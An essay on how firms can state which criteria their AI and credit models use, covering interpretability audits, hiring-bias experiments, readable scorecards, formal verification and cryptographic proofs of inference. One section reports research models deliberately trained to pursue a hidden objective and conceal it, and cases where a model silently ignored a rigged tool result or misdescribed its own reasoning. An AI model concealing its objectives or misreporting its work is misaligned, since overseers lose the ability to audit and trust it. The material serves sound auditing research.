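Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph instead showed two routes that together gave 95. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from human writing but learned to add through a separate process.

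The model's description was still right about the inputs, since both methods depend on 36 and 59. Legal notices mostly concern inputs, so an error about the steps needn't make a notice false. Another of the team's examples is closer to what a notice requires. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and chose visual disturbances as the one other symptom to ask about. The graph ran through internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Pregnancy was by far the strongest influence on those features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to one about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

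A ranking like this for a single output roughly matches the "principal reasons" in Regulation B. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw a small fraction of what the model was doing. At that rate, a lender that refused 1,000 people would have no usable graph for about 750 of them.

### Hiring bias that the reasoning leaves out

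Karvonen and Marks gave language models real CVs with names changed to suggest a different race or sex, and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. A vendor that had tested only the simple prompts would have honestly reported that the model was fair.

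In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name reversed the model's decision on 63 CVs, and neither race nor sex appeared in its written reasoning for any of them.

The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. To find a direction for race, they took the average activations for texts about Black and White people and subtracted one from the other. They then moved each candidate's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. If the group averages along the race direction were 3 and −1, for example, every candidate would get a value of 1. They did the same for sex. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Two of the models lost little performance, but a third lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

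Changing the names had already shown that the models relied on them. The internal edit helped with a harder question that the dialect experiments left open, which is whether a model infers race and then uses the inference. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, and the same internal edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the researchers had found the race direction in texts unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that names and colleges affected the decision partly through a shared internal signal for race. It isn't conclusive, because the direction could also represent something else that the names and colleges have in common.

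Colorado's draft rules would have required a deployer to disclose an inference like this if it was a principal reason for the decision. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't check for such an inference because it has no access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models for the same reason.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In the experiments on gender and hiring, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a 2025 exercise, auditors had to find the common cause of a model's odd behaviour, an objective that Anthropic researchers had hidden in it. The Anthropic researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of the programs that grade language models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to conceal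 this.

Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the answer, found an internal feature for the graders' biases. It was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation. In one example, the model added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. These features had only a weak effect on whether the model added chocolate to a recipe. Most of the influence came from a separate habit of suggesting chocolate for any recipe, so "It adds chocolate to please the grader" would be an incomplete explanation.

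Finding such an objective is much harder without knowing the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier success in this exercise depended crucially on access to the training data. Auditing agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text.

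Their own method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. A description that captures more of the activation should allow a better reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

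According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The tool clearly helped, but auditors using it still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts.

The method has also revealed what a commercial model used for its answer. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and circuit tracing supported this. A lender could have the same problem if its model requests an applicant's official credit score but relies on its own estimate. The lender might see the request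 in its records and wrongly state that the model uses the official score.

These descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur and check them by other means. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that answers specific questions about a model's activations. This is useful to an auditor who wants to ask about race, but the question can suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) identifies invented and vague answers as the main problems. The paper's improved training made the tool more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

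In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of auditing tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and taught them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and did not need access to the audited model's activations.

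Tools that used the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but the gains disappeared on models with stronger training in concealment. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. A developer looking for an unknown criterion should therefore probably start by running the model on many varied inputs, then use its internals to follow up on the results.

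### Doubtful names and competing explanations

An internal feature's label is a guess based on examples. Suppose a feature is strongest on CVs with a two-year employment gap, and a vendor labels it "employment gap". If the feature is equally strong on CVs that mention maternity leave but have no gap, a notice that relies on this label will be wrong about what the model uses. The vendor can check the label by writing CVs that have one property but not the other.

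Sparse autoencoders may not even find the units a model really uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Sensible-looking labels are therefore weak evidence, though this doesn't refute the gender result, where removing the chosen features had a large and specific effect. A team at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

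Patching can also make a model seem to use a feature it doesn't use. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for everyone, but increasing it would raise the score. The score therefore doesn't depend on sex. A researcher looking for a direction that represents sex picks one that mixes a and b equally. Copying a woman's position along this direction into a man's run changes his activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because b is now 1, the score rises, and the model seems to use sex. Copying both activations in full would give (1, 0) and leave the score unchanged.

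*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a debate about this kind of illusion. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching could activate such dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but a firm that told applicants "our model uses sex" on this evidence would be wrong.

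Méloux and colleagues also asked whether a model can have more than one correct internal explanation. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". The researchers listed every part of the network that could compute the output by itself, and found 85. These parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

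In all these explanations, the output depends on both inputs. Competing explanations are therefore less of a problem for "the model relies on income" than for claims about intermediate steps, such as "the model infers race from the college and then uses it". If two accounts fit equally well and only one includes that step, the developer has no basis for claiming that the model performs it. Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use has a similar problem, because whether a program counts as using a proxy depends on how someone divides it into parts.

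Large models may have fewer competing explanations, because they have to use the same components for many tasks. Training the tiny networks on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But larger networks trained on one task had more, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

A model may also handle similar cases in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of the same task can overlap little and fail to explain the model's results on each other's variants. A lender that traced a circuit in its model using salaried applicants shouldn't assume that the same circuit explains the model's decisions about self-employed applicants.

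### Why finding nothing proves little

If a developer removes a model's internal feature for gender and the model's decisions change in the expected way, that is good evidence that the model uses gender. The evidence is stronger if changing the gender in the application has the same effect. One well-checked case is enough to support "the model uses gender", at least for cases like that one. To support "the model does not use gender", the developer would have to rule out every route by which gender could affect any decision, and current tools could miss such a route in many places.

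Marks and colleagues' autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the gender experiment with more specialised autoencoders, which captured additional internal features that explained part of this remainder. Removing the unwanted ones raised accuracy on profession by another 1.7%, so the first search had missed something relevant to the task.

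A tool may also examine the wrong part of the model or be unable to report what the model contains. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their system on a later layer of the model with the hidden objective, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the graders behind them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can become unable to report particular concepts, so an oracle that never mentions race may be unable to report it.

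Ablation can miss an internal feature the model uses when another feature is enough to produce the same output, just as correcting a short credit history changes nothing when heavy credit use is enough for the penalty. This is a practical concern because Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

A failed search is some evidence that a model has no hidden criterion, and the evidence is stronger when the search method succeeds more often. Suppose 100 of 200 hiring models have a hidden criterion, and an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches 15 models and passes 185, of which 85 still have a hidden criterion, so passing lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 46%. With a success rate of 58%, the audit passes 142 models, and 42 of them, or 30%, have a hidden criterion. A developer can estimate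 its own method's success rate by planting known criteria in copies of its model and counting how many the method finds. The estimate will be too high if criteria that arise by accident are harder to find than planted ones.

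## Would a simpler model make the statement true?

A developer that searches a large network for signs of race and finds none still can't say that the network ignores race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously harm people, firms should avoid this problem by using models whose whole rule a person can read.

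Rudin treats an explanation of an unreadable model, or black box, as a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the original in every case, the firm wouldn't need the original. The imitation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in one case out of ten, applicants can't know whether it is wrong in theirs. This description fits LIME well but Shapley values less well, since they divide up one output and don't try to predict others. A readable model needs no imitation because its own calculation explains its output.

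An imitation can also use features that the original model doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The model included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record.

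For the same task, an algorithm called CORELS produced a one-sentence rule. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

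The developer of the short rule can state its criteria truthfully without running experiments, but would have to admit that the model treats men under 21 worse than women of the same age. A simple model would also help the lender with two income columns, because anyone who reads f = x1 can see that the model scores stated income.

### Scorecards, curves and one-way rules

A scorecard is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. Rudin gives one with five lines that predicts arrest within three years of release. For example, being 18 to 24 on release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 2 points means a predicted risk of 73.1%, and 1 point means 50%. If someone scores 2 points when released at 24, the same person released at 25 would score 1, and anyone can see that the age bands are responsible for the lower risk.

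People have written scorecards by hand since the 1920s, but an algorithm can also learn them from data. It looks for the points that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty λ for every line on the card. The penalty keeps the card short, because a line stays only if it reduces the error by more than λ. Finding the best card is computationally hard, but recent algorithms can often do it in minutes for a moderate number of features.

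An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here b is a starting score, and each f is a curve the developer can print. If both very low and very high credit use count as risky, the curve for credit use will be U-shaped, so whoever writes the notices can see when "credit use too high" would be wrong.

The most widely tested version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), also adds terms for selected pairs of features. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that such pairs make additive models substantially more accurate. But if a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 points of risk only when both are present, those points appear in one term shared by both features. The lender can read the term exactly but again has to decide how to divide it between two reasons.

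A monotonic constraint, the one-way rule that some banks impose on their scores, is a weaker requirement, because developers can apply it to models far too complex to read. It makes one sentence true for every applicant: "With everything else the same, a higher income never lowers your score." It doesn't show how much income matters, or whether income mattered more than credit history in a particular refusal.

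### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

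Rudin also suspects, on theoretical grounds, that if many different models are almost equally accurate on the same data (a large Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably readable. This is plausible, but Rudin doesn't present it as a theorem, and it has to be checked against results.

The broadest current results come from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched and keep open to new models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard from this autumn, with 99 entries. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess. An entry rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset than the entry's, as an average percentage.

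| Model | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, many decision trees combined | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, additive curves and pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. But Elo ratings don't measure the size of those wins. Very roughly, if the best method on a dataset had an error of 80, LightGBM's would be 97, the EBM's 101 and the linear model's 121. So a lender that switched from combined decision trees to additive curves would lose little accuracy on average.

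The gap between readable models and the leading models is harder to dismiss. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a network that first learns from many other tables and then predicts new cases by comparing them with the firm's past ones. Such models were not available when Rudin wrote, and they now lead the benchmark by a wide margin. The gap may narrow, since *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model, GAMformer, that produces additive curves. For now, the general claim that readable models are just as accurate on tables is false.

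A simpler model can still be about as accurate as the best one on a particular dataset. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. On the researchers' main set of features, the AUC ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The EBM reached 0.8430, and a foundation model had the highest score, 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

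A firm therefore has to compare models on its own data, and trying one readable method isn't enough. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most refusals, no method was reliably ahead. Rudin proposes that the law could require any firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. That seems a modest demand, and it would show how much accuracy the firm gained by using a model whose criteria it can't read.

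### One scorecard, two main reasons

Even a lender that publishes its entire scorecard must choose what to say in a refusal notice. Suppose the card has two lines, payment history and job tenure, and the pass mark is 100. Everyone agrees that an applicant scored 40 on payment history and 20 on tenure, for a total of 60.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways for a lender to pick the reasons. The lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants.

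| | Payment history | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 20 |
| Average near the pass mark | 70 | 35 |
| Shortfall | **30** | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 38 |
| Shortfall | 5 | **18** |

The main reason is payment history under the first method and job tenure under the second. Both answers are correct, because "furthest below" has no meaning until the lender specifies whom the applicant is compared with. A notice would probably list both factors here, since the card has only two lines. If a card has twelve lines and the notice has room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine whether a factor appears.

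The commentary also accepts any other method that produces "substantially similar" results to either one. Since the two methods can contradict each other, a lender could defend a method that agrees with the first and conflicts with the second. In an archived post, *Innovation spotlight*, the bureau acknowledged that the two example methods date from 1982 and that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models. A later notice on the post says that the post's account of the requirements is incomplete and repeats that lenders must be able to give accurate reasons.

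This applicant can't tell from either reason how to get the loan. Raising only payment history, to 70, would bring the total to 90, and raising only tenure, to 38, would bring it to 78. Neither total is enough, so the applicant would have to improve on both.

### A weight is not an effect

A readable model shows how the score is calculated, but its weights can give a badly wrong picture of what makes people repay loans.

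Suppose that savings affect repayment and job tenure doesn't. Each extra $1,000 of savings lowers the risk of default by 2 percentage points. The lender has no record of savings, but people have on average $500 more for each year they have spent in their job. When a linear model omits a feature x₂, the weight it learns for x₁ is

β₁ + β₂δ,

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights the two features would have if the model included both, and δ is the average change in x₂ for each unit of x₁. Here that is 0 + (−2 × 0.5) = −1, so the model subtracts a point of risk for every year of tenure. If the lender later adds a savings column and retrains, the weight on tenure falls to zero, although nothing about jobs or repayment has changed.

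The lender can truthfully tell an applicant that a longer tenure would have improved the score, but it has no basis for adding that staying in a job makes people better at repaying. An applicant who stays another year and saves nothing will get a better score and be just as likely to default as before.

In a starker case, the heart-attack study's fullest feature set included whether a person had ever had a chest CT scan or a diagnosis of heart disease. Removing those two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Doctors often order the scan or make the diagnosis because of a heart problem, so both are good evidence of a past heart attack, though refusing a scan wouldn't prevent one.

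Being able to read the model doesn't remove proxies either. At the cut-off Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, the EBM detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The average gap over five training runs was 12.8 points. The researchers could see every term that involved sex, including its combinations with age, general health and smoking, and deleting them all reduced the gap to 4.3 points. They attribute most of the disparity to proxies, though by these figures the deleted terms accounted for about two-thirds of it. They reduced the gap to about 1 point by also giving men and women different starting scores and, separately, by retraining the model with different weights on the training cases. A developer that used different starting scores could not truthfully say that its model ignores sex.

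### Where there are no columns to read

Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a short list of pixels would explain nothing. A rule about individual words would miss most of a CV's meaning, and no one has a scorecard that can replace a language model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally do best where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones.

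For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can read the final sum of similarities, and might notice if one of the training pictures used for comparison showed a hospital's metal token instead of a lung. But a deep network still computes each similarity, and the person can't tell whether two heads match in colour, shape or something else.

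### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make a network's decisions readable by splitting the network into two stages. For example, the first stage might score a knee X-ray for each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The second stage then predicts how severe the arthritis is from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. If the design works, the developer can truthfully say that the model's predictions are based on the listed concepts.

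However, a score can include more information than the concept it is named after. Suppose X-rays of two identical knees both show bone spurs, and the first stage scores them 0.91 and 0.97. The second scan comes from a hospital with sicker patients, and the network has learned to score that hospital's scans slightly higher. If the second stage predicts severe arthritis whenever the score exceeds 0.95, the two patients get different results because of where they were scanned. A list of concepts would show "bone spurs: yes" for both.

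Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces it to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't stop the score from encoding anything else. In principle, one score could encode the whole image. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a simple sign of leakage. If the best possible prediction from the true concepts is right 80% of the time and the model is right 86%, the extra 6 points must come from information outside the list.

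High accuracy is no evidence that a model's concepts are named correctly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that, with enough concepts, a model can usually still separate the classes after someone replaces every concept with a random direction in the network's internal numbers. Low measured leakage can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimated leakage as how much more the model's concept scores reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The estimate was 0.052 for the standard design, about twice that for two more flexible designs, and only 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth design's leakage was low because it predicts the answer from the image and largely bypasses its concepts.

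Developers can reduce leakage by passing only "yes" or "no" to the second stage, which would hide the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty when a score differs from what the concept alone would predict. Both methods restrict what the second stage can learn, which may make the model less accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that developers should often accept some leakage because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a leaky model can still respond correctly when experts fix its concepts, if the developer trains it to do so.

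That is a good defence of leakage in a tool that helps a doctor, who can combine its answer with other evidence, but it doesn't help a firm that has to state its criteria. If the model is leaky, the statement "it decides from these twelve concepts" is false, even if the model responds well to corrections. The firm can block the leakage and lose some accuracy, or keep the accuracy and say that the model also uses information the firm can't name.

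Blocking leakage still leaves the first stage unreadable. An employer could have a language model rate each CV from 1 to 5 on experience and two skills, then rank applicants by adding up the ratings on a published scorecard. The employer could truthfully say that the ranking depends only on those three ratings. But if the language model gives lower experience ratings to people who write in African American English, dialect will affect the ranking without appearing on the scorecard.

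## Which claims about a model's criteria can be proved or tested?

An employer that adds up a language model's ratings of each CV can prove how it combines the ratings, but it can't prove that dialect doesn't affect them. It can only rewrite a sample of CVs in another dialect and report how often the ratings change. The table lists common claims about models, roughly in order of how firmly they can be supported, strongest first.

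| Claim | Evidence | Access a checker needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We trained it on past loans to predict missed payments" | training code, data and logs | the developer's records | a log or dataset that conflicts with the claim |
| "The score can't depend on the sex field" | the program never receives the field | code and data feeds | the field, or a copy of it, among the inputs |
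| "Changing the age field never changes a decision" | a formal proof | the weights | one pair of cases with different decisions |
| "These facts were enough for a refusal" | a formal proof | the weights | an approved case with the same facts |
| "The audited version made this decision" | a cryptographic proof | a fingerprint of the audited version | a proof that fails the check |
| "With an income 5,000 higher you would have passed" | one more run of the model | queries to the same version | a refusal on that run |
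| "Changing the name changes at most 0.1% of decisions" | a random sample of pairs | queries and a fair sample | a new sample with clearly more changes |
| "The model ignores race in every form" | failed searches only | full access, which is still not enough | one decision that depends on race or a proxy for it |

Claims about how the developer trained the model are the easiest to make truthfully, but they reveal little about what the model learned. For example, the lender's three income models could all have had the same training records. A firm that adapts another company's model can vouch only for its own part of the training.

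### Proving that a field never matters

If a program never receives a field, changing that field alone can't change the output. To use this proof, a checker has to examine the whole program, not only the model. For example, the software may use a seemingly harmless applicant number to fetch a record that contains the applicant's sex.

When the model does receive the field, the developer needs formal verification, which proves a statement about every input in a stated range. A test covers only the cases someone runs. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a tool for proving that a protected trait never changes a network's decision, and illustrates it with a toy hiring network. The network has two ordinary inputs, a (from 1 to 5) and b (from 0 to 5), and a protected trait s, which is 0 or 1. It hires anyone whose output is above zero:

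output = 0.2 × (2a + 0.5s + 1.2b) − max(0, −0.2a + 0.7s + 0.4b).

The tool first computes the range of outputs for each value of s, which is −0.2 to 2.64 when s is 0 and −0.8 to 2.37 when s is 1. Both ranges include zero, so they don't show whether s changes the decision. The tool then splits the cases into smaller groups and recomputes the ranges. When a is 4 or 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36. Both are above zero, so the network hires everyone in this group whatever the value of s, which settles 12 of the 30 possible pairs at once. But when a is 1 and b is 3, the output is 0.12 if s is 0 and −0.48 if s is 1, which refutes the claim that s never changes the decision.

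The researchers ran the tool on 32 networks that predicted outcomes such as credit risk, income and reoffending. In every network, they found at least one pair that refuted the claim. The tool could prove that age, sex or race made no difference in 19% to 99.8% of possible cases, depending on the network. One credit network had more than 435 trillion possible cases, which would take almost 14 years to test at a million a second. The tool proved the claim for 58% of them in under seven seconds. These percentages give every possible case equal weight, so they don't measure the share of real cases the proof covers.

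Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, describe an earlier check of 25 of these networks that refuted the claim for 19, verified it for none and left 6 undecided. They propose starting with a network verified to ignore the trait, then restricting training so that no update can make the network depend on it. This works, but the guarantee is no stronger than the one a developer gets by leaving the field out, because a network that never responds to a field could compute the same outputs without it. Proxies can still affect the result. Verification is more useful for a field the firm has to keep. For example, a lender whose model receives both income figures might want to prove that the stated one never changes a decision.

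### How large a model can be

Verifying a network is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. A method that always reaches an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods sometimes return "unknown", but they never verify a false claim if the software is correct.

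This year's verification contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Many of the contest's image tasks are narrower than a claim about a criterion, because they test only whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label. Proving that age never matters requires comparing two runs of the network for every possible applicant. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as harder and much less explored. The largest network in the *FairQuant* tests had 10,000 neurons. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a protected trait could change income predictions in networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, and obtained proofs for 89% and 87% of cases,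 respectively.

Some contest tasks also check one-way rules, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". A lender could use this kind of proof to support the claim that a higher income never lowers a score, even if the lender didn't build that rule into the model.

Many lenders use combined decision trees rather than neural networks. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and everyone in a region gets the same score. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many regions would get a clearly different score if only certain features changed. On models with 10 to 100 trees, each three to six levels deep, their tool solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within half an hour each, while the best rival solved 721. They suggest that a regulator could require that no more than 1%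 of the input space be sensitive in this way. This rule would be clear, but it would count a region with no applicants as much as one with thousands.

A proof usually covers an idealised network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds its numbers. An applicant very close to the cut-off could therefore get a decision that the proof rules out. Some tools check the program with its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

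No current method can prove that an applicant's name never affects a large language model's verdict on a CV. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten fragments long. Access to the weights helps, but not enough for large language models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for these models cover, for example, the surrounding software or a particular distribution of prompts, but not the model's worst-case behaviour. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) obtained proofs for a language task at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only for a declared set of inputs and for a component the researchers had built rather than the model's original mechanism.

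### Facts that were enough for a refusal

Verification can also support a statement about one decision. A logic-based explanation gives a sufficient set of features, meaning that if those features keep this applicant's values, the decision stays the same whatever the values of the others are. The set is also minimal, so if any feature were removed from it, the remaining ones would no longer guarantee the decision.

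Suppose a lender adds income in thousands to 5 points for each year of credit history and approves anyone who reaches 80. Incomes can range from 20 to 100 and histories from 0 to 10 years. An applicant with an income of 40 and four years of history scores 60 and is refused. Neither value alone guarantees refusal, since ten years of history would raise the score to 90 and an income of 100 would raise it to 120, so the explanation has to name both. But if the software caps histories at seven years, someone with an income of 40 can't score above 75, and income alone is enough to explain the refusal. Because the explanation depends on the ranges the lender declares, the lender should publish them with it.

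To find such a set in a network, the software starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. A verifier checks whether the decision could change if that feature were free to vary. If not, the software leaves the feature out. *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) note that one decision can have several such explanations. If a short credit history and heavy credit use are each enough for a refusal, the explanation will include whichever the software tries to remove last.

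A sufficient set of features must guarantee the model's decision without exception. This is a much stronger requirement than the matching test that Blattner and colleagues used on credit models, where even the best tools left some exceptions. For a model with hundreds of features, a sufficient set may therefore be far too long for a refusal notice.

It also takes a lot of computation, because every removal requires another verification. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds this up by verifying a simplified network first. The resulting set is still sufficient for the original network, but it may include unnecessary features. *FAME* (2026) uses approximations to produce the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs.

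### Proving which model made the decision

An auditor's findings help an applicant only if the deployer uses the model that the auditor examined. Cryptography can establish this without revealing the weights. During the audit, the developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that the developer can't later match to different weights. For each decision, the developer's software then produces a proof that the committed weights give that decision for the given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

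Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 word fragments, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to generate it. Proving times are falling quickly, though. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-fragment answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, because the software had to prove each fragment separately. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The fastest that Xia and colleagues list is from the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 fragments a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, a 2,000-fragment answer would take about 38 seconds.

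Few buyers can get such proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and concluded that proofs for the largest models still needed research. Trusted hardware, in which a chip certifies which program it is running, is faster but requires trust in the chip's maker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only part of the calculation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this method cut the time from 388 seconds to milliseconds but increased the proof's size from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes.

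A proof of this kind would have helped with the vendor that retrained its ranking tool before telling employers, because any rejection made after the retraining but before employers were told would have failed a check against the old version's fingerprint. But the proof identifies only the model and the input, so a model that relies on race would also pass. The proof is therefore useful only together with an audit of what the model relies on.

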